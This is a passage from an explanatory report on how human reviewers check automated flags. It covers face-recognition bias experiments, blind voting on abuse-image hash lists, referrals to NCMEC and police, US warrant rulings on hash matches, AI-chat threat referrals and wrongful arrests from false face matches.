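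Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured both in an experiment with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, of whom they excluded 33 for misjudging celebrity faces. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair carried each label for about half of these volunteers, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer.

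| Label | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75%, but the labels changed which mistakes people made. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ enough to show a loss, but response bias (c) clearly differed between the two labels. The volunteers compared faces about as well as before but needed less evidence to give the answer the label suggested. The researchers describe the effect as a full step on the rating scale, which is true of answers near the middle, but the average shift across all pairs was 0.39 of a step.

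More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than distrusted a computer's (8%), yet labels from both sources changed their answers equally. Replacing the machine's label with a colleague's would therefore not stop the label from swaying the reviewer.

In a queue of flags, every item in effect carries the label "match". Suppose the invented platform's reviewers would confirm 90% of targets and 5% of harmless items if they didn't know a detector had flagged the items. If knowing this lowers their c by 0.11, the difference the experiment found between the "same person" label and no label, they would confirm about 92% and 6.2% instead. Each day they would confirm about 160 more targets and 1,240 more harmless items, and precision after review would fall from 62% to 57%. An operator could weaken this effect by mixing unflagged items into the queue, but that would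 take more of reviewers' time and intrude on more people's privacy.

The same laboratory repeated the experiment two years later in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022). The difference in c between the two labels was 0.21, almost the same as the original 0.22, but with only 51 people it was not statistically significant. When the researchers digitally masked one face in each pair, the difference grew to 0.45. People then accepted 33% of false matches labelled "same person" and 13% of those labelled "different people", and they were no less confident than people who saw unmasked faces. Labels therefore seem to influence reviewers more when the picture is less informative.

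Telling people to disregard the label doesn't reliably help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann with an invented algorithm that was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. Participants followed its labels even when told to ignore them.

### What to show about the detector, and when

Experiments with a real algorithm seem at first to contradict the finding that sensitivity stays the same. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants had help from software that was right about 93% of the time. Their accuracy differed by 19% in one experiment and 29% in another depending on whether the software was right, and d′ was lower when it was wrong.

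Part of that drop comes from how the researchers grouped the answers. Howard's volunteers accepted 72% of true matches and 17% of false ones when the labels were correct (a d′ of about 1.5), and 66% and 25% when the labels were wrong (about 1.1). Sorting the answers by whether the label was right therefore makes a shift in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. The pairs that real software gets wrong are probably also harder for people.

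Difficulty isn't the whole explanation. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), the simulated system erred only on the pairs that people judged most accurately, at over 89%. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct decisions. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person with the system's help was less accurate than the system alone, though a skilled minority did better. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be a worthwhile safeguard if they remove false matches that would lead to an arrest.

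Showing the detector's score as well as its verdict adds little. In the experiments with the real algorithm, a similarity percentage raised participants' accuracy by about 1%, and only when the algorithm was right. It also made them more certain of their answers. The scores of wrong predictions clustered around the cut-off, so a score in that range was a sign of possible error, but participants failed to use it. An operator could instead send flags with scores near the cut-off to a second reviewer, without showing either reviewer the score.

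The evidence on telling reviewers how often the detector errs is mixed. Using masked faces, Barragan and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. The difference in c between labels was 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group, compared with 0.45 when they had stated no figure. The later experiments with real software found no significant difference between stated accuracies of 95%, 70% and "unknown".

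If an operator does state a figure, it should be the precision of the flags in that queue. The invented platform's detector classifies 99% of all items correctly, but only 8% of its flags are right. A reviewer who knows only the 99% figure will trust flags far too much.

Layout can also influence the choice. Italy's police use a system called SARI, which compares a suspect's picture with over 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds and then had them search lists of 50. When the face was absent, people made fewer wrong picks from a grid than from a column of four or from single pictures. Research on eyewitness line-ups, however, has usually found fewer wrong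 picks when witnesses see one face at a time, so police forces should test their own screens before adopting that format.

Changing when people see the advice is the most promising option, although the evidence is still thin. One finding is that people follow wrong advice less if they decide before seeing it, but the researchers who tested the real software call this "preliminary". Merely letting people choose when to see advice did not help in the first experiment of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). The 80 participants asked for the prediction on 27% of pairs and followed it more readily when they had asked, but they were no more accurate overall than when the prediction was always visible.

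A study that Kokje and colleagues cite gives better support for an independent first judgement. In that study, combining the separate judgements of one professional face examiner and one algorithm gave perfect accuracy. But such examiners can spend far longer on a case than a content reviewer or an officer in the street.

### What London's officers did with early matches

In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, after observing six of the force's trial deployments. They analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 26 credible and tried to stop those people, but lost four in the crowd. They checked the identity of the other 22 and found that the match was correct for eight and wrong for 14.

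If all the officers' rejections were right, they caught 16 of 30 wrong matches, just over half. Their review was useful, but most of the people they stopped and identified had still been wrongly matched. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers tended to treat a match as a reason to stop someone rather than as information to assess first. That resembles a shifted criterion, though street observations can't separate the influence of the match from that of poor images, time pressure or the difficulty of comparing strangers' faces.

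The force's alerts are now far more precise, so a presumption to intervene would usually be correct. But that presumption would also make the rare false alert harder to stop. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that the false matches that remain at stricter settings are harder for people to detect.

### Three votes on the same picture

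Organisations that build lists of known abuse images often require several people to confirm a picture before its hash goes on the list. An error on the list can spread widely, because many companies act on hash matches without further review. For *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) of Delft University of Technology interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations and then tested the practice with the Dutch police.

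Five of the organisations manage hash databases, and their rules vary widely. Two require three votes, but one hides earlier votes from reviewers and the other does not. Another uses anything from one vote to more than three, depending on how ambiguous the picture is. A fourth reduced its requirement from three votes to two after an internal evaluation found that the third vote added little. The last lets its members add hashes and dispute one another's entries. The experts split evenly on whether two votes or three should be standard. All of them mentioned the psychological strain of viewing the material, which every extra vote increases.

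For the experiment, one Dutch police expert selected and classified 2,031 images and videos. Two other police evaluators, who do this work daily, then sorted the same items into CSAM, animal pornography and other. They judged 1,000 items without access to earlier verdicts, and for the other 1,031 they could open a tab to see how colleagues had voted. The police system records some near-duplicates separately, so the results cover 1,140 files for the first group and 1,373 for the second.

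The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each person uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The blind evaluators agreed on 89.4% of files and, judging from their kappa, would have agreed on about 68% by chance. Their agreement was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

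| | Earlier votes hidden | Earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Reviewers can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose half of the items are targets, and two reviewers each judge 90% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of items, for a kappa of 0.64, and both wrongly confirm only 1% of harmless items. If the second reviewer copies the first, kappa rises to 1, but each is still right 90% of the time, and together they wrongly confirm 10% of harmless items. The copied vote makes the verdict look more certain without adding any information.

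The Delft study can't show how much of the rise was copying. The researchers counted three matching votes as the truth, so they had no separate measure of accuracy. The evaluators also saw different items in the two conditions and always did the blind ones first. But one evaluator said that in doubtful cases they had looked at others' answers, though they might also refuse to follow a vote they could not defend in court. One evaluator agreed with the other slightly more often when voting third (98.0%) than when voting second (96.2%), which suggests some influence from earlier votes.

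With votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers disagreed on 8.4% of files. The published counts, 1,257 agreements and 126 disagreements, add up to ten more than the total, so the number of disagreements should probably be 116. Because of limits in the police system, the researchers could not calculate the disagreement rate for the blind condition, where it would probably have been higher.

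Rottier and colleagues at one point discuss the 8% as a false-positive rate, but a disagreement means only that someone was wrong, possibly by missing a target. The two later evaluators disagreed with each other on only about 3% of files. On most of the contested files, they apparently agreed with each other against the first reviewer rather than simply following the vote they could see.

In a focus group on 49 disputed items, the two evaluators most often attributed their disagreement to series recognition. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks harmless alone can count as CSAM if it belongs to a series with at least one explicit image, and sometimes only one evaluator recognised the series. They also disagreed about age, especially when the image was poor or the child's ethnicity was unfamiliar to them, and about pose and framing. One pointed out that a picture might just show a girl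 at a nudist campsite. When unsure, they tended to choose "other", which protects innocent people but misses some abuse. One evaluator said they had reviewed 120,000 images the day before.

The researchers recommend three blind votes for material that may serve as criminal evidence, and usually two for content moderation, with a third when a reviewer is uncertain. Saving the third vote for hard cases makes sense because the disagreements followed recognisable patterns. But a confident reviewer may not notice that a case is hard. Disagreement between two blind reviewers is a better trigger for the third vote because it doesn't depend on either of them feeling uncertain.

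### Medical photographs and missing context

Series recognition is a case where more context improves a verdict. For the medical photographs that Google flagged in 2021, the missing context would have pointed towards innocence. Hill (2022) described two fathers in The New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal*. One, in San Francisco, photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the pictures to Google's cloud storage. Google disabled his account and reported him, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

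Google's reviewers had looked at the pictures. The company told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness, and that it had also found a problematic video in the account. The father explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected. Police obtained his searches, location history, messages and files from Google under a warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still didn't restore the account. A father in Houston who had photographed his son for a doctor also lost his account, and the police cleared him too.

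A second reviewer with the same cropped view might well have reached the same verdict. Blind review only requires hiding other people's conclusions, so reviewers can still see the context. A caption, the date or the neighbouring pictures may explain why someone took a photograph, and in these cases a message from the doctor's office would have explained nearly everything.

But providing context usually means exposing more private material. If the platform's reviewers opened the surrounding messages for every flag, they would read the messages around 99,900 harmless items a day. If they opened them only after initially deciding to confirm a flag, the number would fall to 4,995. The operator could limit the exposure further by showing only what bears on a stated question, such as the caption or whether the picture went to a clinic, and by recording every request for context.

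Asking the user requires no search, but it could warn an abuser to destroy evidence. It is therefore a poor choice when the abuse is unmistakable, and a much better one for a single ambiguous picture with no sign of danger. The operator must then have someone who can reverse the decision read the answer. In San Francisco, a reviewer who gave weight to the father's explanation could have restored his account without reading anything else. The police search that cleared him was far more intrusive than reading one message from a nurse would have been.

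### A workable order

The reviewer should begin with the item itself and a neutral question, such as "Which of these rules, if any, does this break?" The screen shows no score, suspected category or earlier vote. For a face alert, the reviewer sees the two photographs without the word "match". The system saves the reviewer's verdict and degree of certainty. The review of most harmless flags can end here. A reviewer who sees the beach photograph and finds nothing wrong has no reason to open the rest of the family's album.

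If the reviewer wants to confirm the flag or is unsure, the system then reveals the kind of detector, the known image that a hash resembled, and the precision of similar flags. The reviewer can request limited context and change the verdict. The system keeps both verdicts, so the operator can see how often the detector information changes people's minds. The reviewer also records a short reason, such as apparent age, pose or membership of a known series, but "the detector flagged it" should not be an acceptable reason.

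Before a severe action, such as closing an account or reporting someone to the police, a second reviewer judges the item without seeing the first verdict. EU law will require two people to verify some face matches separately, but an operator can apply the same rule to any serious decision. The table is based on the assumptions that each review takes one minute, that reviewers make mistakes independently, and that all of the platform's confirmed flags count as severe.

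| Procedure | Targets confirmed a day | Harmless items confirmed a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8,100 | 4,995 | 62% | 1,815 |
| Second reviewer copies the first half the time | 7,695 | about 2,620 | 75% | 2,033 |
| Second reviewer is blind, both must confirm | 7,290 | about 250 | 97% | 2,033 |
| Second is blind, a blind third settles disagreements | 8,019 | about 490 | 94% | 2,126 |

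Adding a third reviewer recovers most of the targets the second wrongly rejects, but takes about 93 more hours a day. These gains would be smaller if the reviewers made the same mistakes.

If the second queue contains only confirmed flags, its reviewers will soon infer the first verdict even when it is hidden, so the operator should mix in flags that the first reviewer rejected. On the platform, adding as many rejected flags as confirmed ones would take another 218 hours of review a day. About 120 of the added flags would be real targets that the first reviewer had wrongly rejected, and the second reviewers would catch most of these.

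## Passing a confirmed flag to police or other responders

Once reviewers have confirmed a flag, the operator may hand the case to people who can search a home or make an arrest. Those people never saw the review queue or heard the reviewers' doubts, so they depend on the referral, the message that passes the case on. It needs to state who reviewed the flag, what they saw, how certain they are and what nobody has checked yet.

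| | Suspected abuse image | Threat in an AI chat | Face match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was seen | The file, the account and the upload time | The user's messages and the model's replies | Both photographs, in their original quality |
| Who reviewed it | Whether a person opened this file | Whether the reviewer read the whole conversation | Who compared the faces, and what they already knew |
| How certain they are | Any doubt about age or context | How credible and how imminent the threat seems | A possible lead, with the other candidates |
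| What remains unchecked | Who was using the account | Whether the user has a weapon or a target | Where the person was at the time |

A platform can state how certain it is of a flag with almost no extra work. The hypothetical platform, which uses two blind reviewers and a third to settle disagreements, confirms about 8,500 flags a day, and 94% of them are right. That figure is 97% when the first two reviewers agree, but only 75% when the third has to decide. If the referral includes the vote, an officer can see which cases need more checking before a search.

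### Reports of child sexual abuse

American companies must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it. The clearing house received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent about 170,000 of the reports and companies sent the rest. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

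Most reports (77%) concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC linked another 1.9 million to a particular American state. That averages about 31,000 reports, or 85 a day, for each of the country's 61 regional task forces for internet crimes against children. Only 48% of the reported images and 28% of the videos were unique.

More than 10% of the companies' reports contained too little information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC still makes these available to federal police, but it can't send them to a local force. Amazon's AI division alone sent 1.1 million reports about suspected CSAM in data for training AI models, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says they contained no actionable information. Even if Amazon's flags were all correct, police could not use these reports to identify a suspect.

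It is hard to say how many of the 21.3 million reports were useful. NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million to police and classed more than 4.5 million as "informational", meaning the company supplied too little information or the picture was viral and already familiar. Those figures add up to 23.3 million, about two million more than NCMEC received, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference.

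Thin reports and overloaded police both reduce the number of targets that anyone can act on:

share of targets police can act on = end-to-end recall × share of referrals with enough information × share that police examine in time

The invented platform correctly confirms 8,019 of its 10,000 daily targets, an end-to-end recall of 80%. If 10% of its reports lack a location and police examine two-thirds of the others in time, they can act on 48% of the targets. Examining even two-thirds would take a large staff. At the rate EDRi gives for Britain's National Crime Agency, 200 people for 100,000 alerts a year, triaging all of this platform's reports would take about 6,200 people.

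In February 2026 Fallon McNulty, who heads NCMEC's division for exploited children, told the jury in New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta that the company had sent an overwhelming number of reports that were often unhelpful. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) summarises her testimony. Some reports repeated the same viral pictures and memes. Others concerned hacked accounts but named only the original owner, which led police to dead ends. McNulty wrote to Meta in 2023 that its reports lacked credibility with police. At the time, about two-thirds of the task-force units were refusing Meta's tips.

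The hacked accounts show that a reviewer can be right about a picture even when the referral identifies an innocent person. Refusing tips is worse for children, because a unit that refuses all of a company's tips also rejects the correct ones.

Meta's lawyers answered by stressing its long support for NCMEC. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had told Congress in January 2024 that Meta finds and reports more of this material than anyone else in the industry. Under cross-examination, McNulty explained that the law requires companies to report but lets them choose what to include, and she said NCMEC had seen improvement over the last two years or so. The law also fines companies that knowingly fail to report, so a company that is unsure about a picture is safer sending a vague report than none.

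Public pressure seems to have helped. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley opened an inquiry into Meta and seven other companies, which together sent 81% of the reports in 2025 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*). NCMEC had complained to him that many companies advertise how many reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information, though it said Meta's and X.AI's reports had improved in 2025 (The Messenger, *Grassley releases new information on online child exploitation*, 2026). NCMEC later wrote that all eight companies had significantly improved (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*). The share of reports with a usable location would be a good way to check this, since sending more reports doesn't by itself raise it.

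### When police need a warrant to open the file

In the United States, police may need a warrant to look at a file if no company employee has opened it. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company has already examined something, police may repeat that examination without a warrant but need one to go further. The Supreme Court applied this private-search rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after staff at a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

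Hash matching makes the rule hard to apply. The company's software has compared the file with a list, but nobody has looked at the file. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether an officer who then opens the file goes further than the company did.

| Case | Court | What happened | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (2016) | Tenth Circuit | AOL's filter matched one of four pictures in an email; NCMEC opened the email and all four | NCMEC went beyond AOL's search |
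| *Reddick* (2018) | Fifth Circuit | Microsoft's software matched files; a detective opened them | No warrant needed |
| *Miller* (2020) | Sixth Circuit | Google's software matched files; a detective opened them | No warrant needed |
| *Wilson* (2021) | Ninth Circuit | Google's software matched four pictures; an officer opened them | Warrant needed |
| *Maher* (2024) | Second Circuit | Google's software matched a file; an officer opened it | Warrant needed, but the evidence stood |

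In *Ackerman*, Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC is part of the government or its agent, so its analysts must comply with the Fourth Amendment too. AOL's software had matched only one attachment, so the email and the other three pictures could have revealed anything about the sender. Gorsuch left open whether NCMEC could have opened only the matching picture.

The Ninth Circuit answered that question for the western states in *Wilson*. A Google employee had once looked at copies of the four pictures and classified them as abuse, but nobody at Google had opened the files in Luke Wilson's account. Google knew only that the files matched something on its list, and the officer who opened them learned what they showed. The court overturned Wilson's conviction. A year earlier, a California appeals court had approved the same search in a separate state prosecution.

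In *Maher*, the court reached the same view of the search but let prosecutors use the evidence under the good-faith exception, because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. A defendant can therefore be convicted using evidence from a search that violated the warrant requirement.

The judges in *Reddick* and *Miller* reasoned that a hash match makes it almost certain what a file shows, so an officer who opens it learns nothing important that the company didn't already know. This reasoning is persuasive if the company's list of hashes is accurate. But Meta's bank of forbidden images once contained a political cartoon, and a company with such an error on its list would be almost certain that a matching file shows something it doesn't.

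The argument from certainty doesn't apply to the beach photograph, because the photograph matched nothing on the list and a classifier's score is much weaker evidence than a hash match. If a reviewer opened it and wrongly confirmed the flag, police could look at that one picture without a warrant, but not at the rest of the family's album. A referral should therefore state for every file whether a person opened it, and NCMEC's reporting form has a field for this. If the company leaves that field blank, careful officers will seek a warrant before opening the file, which takes time.

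A company could save the police that work by opening every hash match before reporting it, but its reviewers would then have to look at known abuse images that hash matching lets them avoid. Congress can't easily solve this problem by ordering companies to look, because a company that searches under legal compulsion may become an agent of the government, and its search could then require a warrant. Federal law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it.

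### Threats in conversations with AI

AI companies have to judge whether a conversation justifies calling the police, usually with much weaker evidence than a picture of a crime. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined it, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user carried out the killings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

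O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company concluded that the user had broken its rules but that the account did not warrant a referral, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. By the measures used so far, this was a success, since the detector raised a correct flag and the reviewers confirmed it. But although the ban protected the service, nobody outside the company learned of the danger.

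The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. It then gave that account to the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring conversations, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and regular checks of the automated system's thresholds for flagging possible violence.

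According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, probably before the killings. The letter doesn't mention any attempt to apply the new criteria to accounts that reviewers had already closed. Rechecking old cases would be sensible whenever an operator loosens its criteria, since there are few of them and someone has already read them.

OpenAI reportedly used to make 15 to 30 referrals to law enforcement a year. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is an annual rate of over 800, or about 27 to 53 times the earlier figure if both counts cover the same kinds of referral. The increase doesn't show whether OpenAI's judgement has improved.

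The number of referrals OpenAI makes doesn't show how many of the users planning attacks it referred. If 20 users in a quarter were planning an attack, 200 referrals could include 18 of them or only two.

| | Attackers referred, of 20 | Other people referred | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 18 | 182 | 90% | 9% |
| Poor judgement | 2 | 198 | 10% | 1% |

The total would also rise if more people used ChatGPT, if the detector improved or if the company became more anxious after Tumbler Ridge. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them or how many led to charges. To judge the new criteria, outsiders would need to know the outcomes of the referrals and have some idea of what happened to the users whom reviewers considered but didn't refer. OpenAI has promised a safety report every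 six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing these figures.

Even reviewers with good judgement would send the police after 182 people who weren't planning anything. That may be justified to prevent 18 attacks if an officer only asks a few questions. It is much harder to defend if police make arrests, or if precision is 1%.

OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. In one, a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT for two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the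 referral omitted text that could show a judge whether the man raised the idea of violence himself or was answering a question.

Other AI companies also make referrals, some about threats that are easier to verify. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A company that receives such a warning can check its own records for the intrusion, but when someone has only written about violence, police may have nothing to check except the person.

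### A gun alert that reviewers had cancelled

In October 2025 an AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student holding an empty crisp packet as possibly carrying a gun. The school district's safety staff reportedly reviewed the alert and cancelled it. But the principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more police. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old before they found the packet.

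The reviewers judged the alert correctly, but this made no difference to the student because the alert reached the police by one route and the cancellation went by another. Discord's bug similarly left people banned after reviewers had cleared them. The consequences for the student could have been far worse, since officers who expect a gunman have seconds to decide what they are seeing.

A school could prevent this by letting staff call the police only from the alert, with its current status on the screen. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, and the system should repeat it until each of them acknowledges it. The police dispatcher should also receive the flagged image. In a real shooting, every second of delay can lead to more deaths, which is a reason to act before the review is finished. Staff could lock the doors at once, since that is easy to undo, and send for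 armed officers when a reviewer confirms the weapon or fails to answer within a few seconds.

### Arrests on false face matches

Live street cameras use face recognition to look for known people, while detectives use it to search a large database for the name of an unknown suspect in a picture. This search can return someone whose only connection with the crime is a similar face.

The risk grows with the size of the database. The police system in St. Louis, Missouri, searched more than 250,000 mug shots, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. If software wrongly matched one innocent person in 100,000, a search of that database would return 2.5 innocent people on average. If the culprit were also in the database and the software found them, each candidate would have roughly a 29% chance of being the right person (1 ÷ 3.5). If the culprit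 were not in the database, the chance would be zero, however similar the faces looked.

In Jacksonville, Florida, a man bought a stolen car in a supermarket car park in April 2025. Investigators ran the seller's face through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". That figure is a similarity score and doesn't mean there was an 85% chance that Richardson sold the car. He lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is wrong to assume it decided the case. Reason could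 identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where she says she has never been. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had face recognition software and sent its result to Fargo as intelligence. Their chief described the result as a potential suspect "with similar features". A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and she became the suspect (Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026)). Prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records showing purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

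Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his department would not have allowed the West Fargo software. His successor told Fox News that Tennessee had held Lipps on a probation violation (*Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*). The false match accounts for the fraud charges, but if that's right, it may not account for all of her time in jail in Tennessee. At a press conference in March 2026, Fargo officials acknowledged errors in the investigation.

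Lipps sued in September 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* summarises her complaint, which alleges that West Fargo's police declined to seek charges on the same match because nothing corroborated it. The complaint also alleges that Fargo's police presented the match as a positive identification, and that the detective overlooked a tattoo on Lipps's neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, police treated "similar features" as an identification after the match passed from one department to another, although nobody had learned anything new about where Lipps had been.

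In both cases an officer or a witness confirmed the software's match, but people and software can both mistake a look-alike for the right person, as in the stop of Shaun Thompson. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in a Maryland jail, a detective swore that he had confirmed the match by comparing photographs. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her, considers this verification worthless. Automation bias may make the comparison even weaker. The match had also come from a stranger on a mailing list for police and private investigators, so the detective could hardly have known how good the search was.

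The ACLU's count of Americans wrongly arrested after a false match had reached 15 by June 2026, and another researcher counted at least 16 in September. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts without the number of searches. The counts are also minimums, since a defendant may never learn that police used the software.

### Why a photo line-up doesn't check a face match

Police often try to corroborate a face match by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among pictures of other people, known as fillers. This adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because the software picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, while officers choose the fillers for resembling the candidate. A witness with a good memory is therefore likely to pick the candidate even if the candidate is innocent.

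The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much a witness's pick in a line-up raises the odds of guilt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a witness picks the candidate 70% of the time when the candidate is guilty. If police found the candidate through evidence unrelated to looks, such as a fingerprint, a witness might pick an innocent candidate 5% of the time. The pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by 14 (0.70 ÷ 0.05). If the software chose the candidate as a look-alike, a witness might pick an innocent one 50% of the time, and the pick multiplies the odds by only 1.4 (0.70 ÷ 0.50).

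| How police found the candidate | Chance of guilt before the line-up | Factor from the witness's pick | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence unrelated to appearance | 29% | 14 | 85% |
| Face search | 29% | 1.4 | 36% |

A judge who treats the second line-up like the first will greatly overestimate the strength of the case against the suspect. Asking a second witness doesn't solve the problem, because the same resemblance may mislead both witnesses. In Richardson's case, for example, police showed the line-up to the buyer and his brother.

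Officers can make a mistaken match worse. In St. Louis, police searched with a blurred picture of a man in a hood and a medical mask, and the results included Christopher Gatlin. They put his photograph in a line-up of six for the victim of an assault, a security guard with a brain injury who had repeatedly said he couldn't remember his attackers. Biometric Update describes body-camera footage in which the guard first leaned towards another man, then chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. In 2024 a judge threw out the identification because the officers had departed from accepted procedures.

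Evidence that doesn't depend on the face is a much better check. Bank records cleared Lipps, and Richardson had his time cards. These records existed before the arrests, and requesting them would have taken a detective less time than an extradition.

Police sometimes set aside evidence against a match. Robert Dillon, whom police in Jacksonville Beach arrested for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's, told them he had been more than 300 miles away. They used the face match to discount his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit alleges that a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of his vehicles in the county around the time of the incident, and that the officer left this out of the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the suspect's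 picture and the physical differences between the two men. On this account, the judge who signed the warrant, the last person who could have stopped the arrest, received only the evidence that pointed towards Dillon.

### The Kentucky ruling

In 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, Chad Meredith, ruled on a warrant of this kind. A man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and Detective Ryan Kilmer searched for his face using face recognition software. The software returned a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer swore that he had found the mug shot using investigative tools and that it matched the man in the video, but he didn't mention face recognition. His department's policy said that a face recognition match can't justify an arrest without further investigation.

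Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after he proved he had been working in Nebraska on the day in question. Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked the court to rule for him without hearing evidence.

Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports Judge Meredith's reasoning. American police need probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that a person committed a crime, before they arrest someone. Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't allow a detective to let AI decide whether probable cause exists. Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established right, and argued that no earlier case forbade relying on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that some conduct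 is so obviously unlawful that no earlier case is necessary. He compared unquestioning trust in the software to walking down a street and asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. He added that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but that any reasonable officer would know more work was needed.

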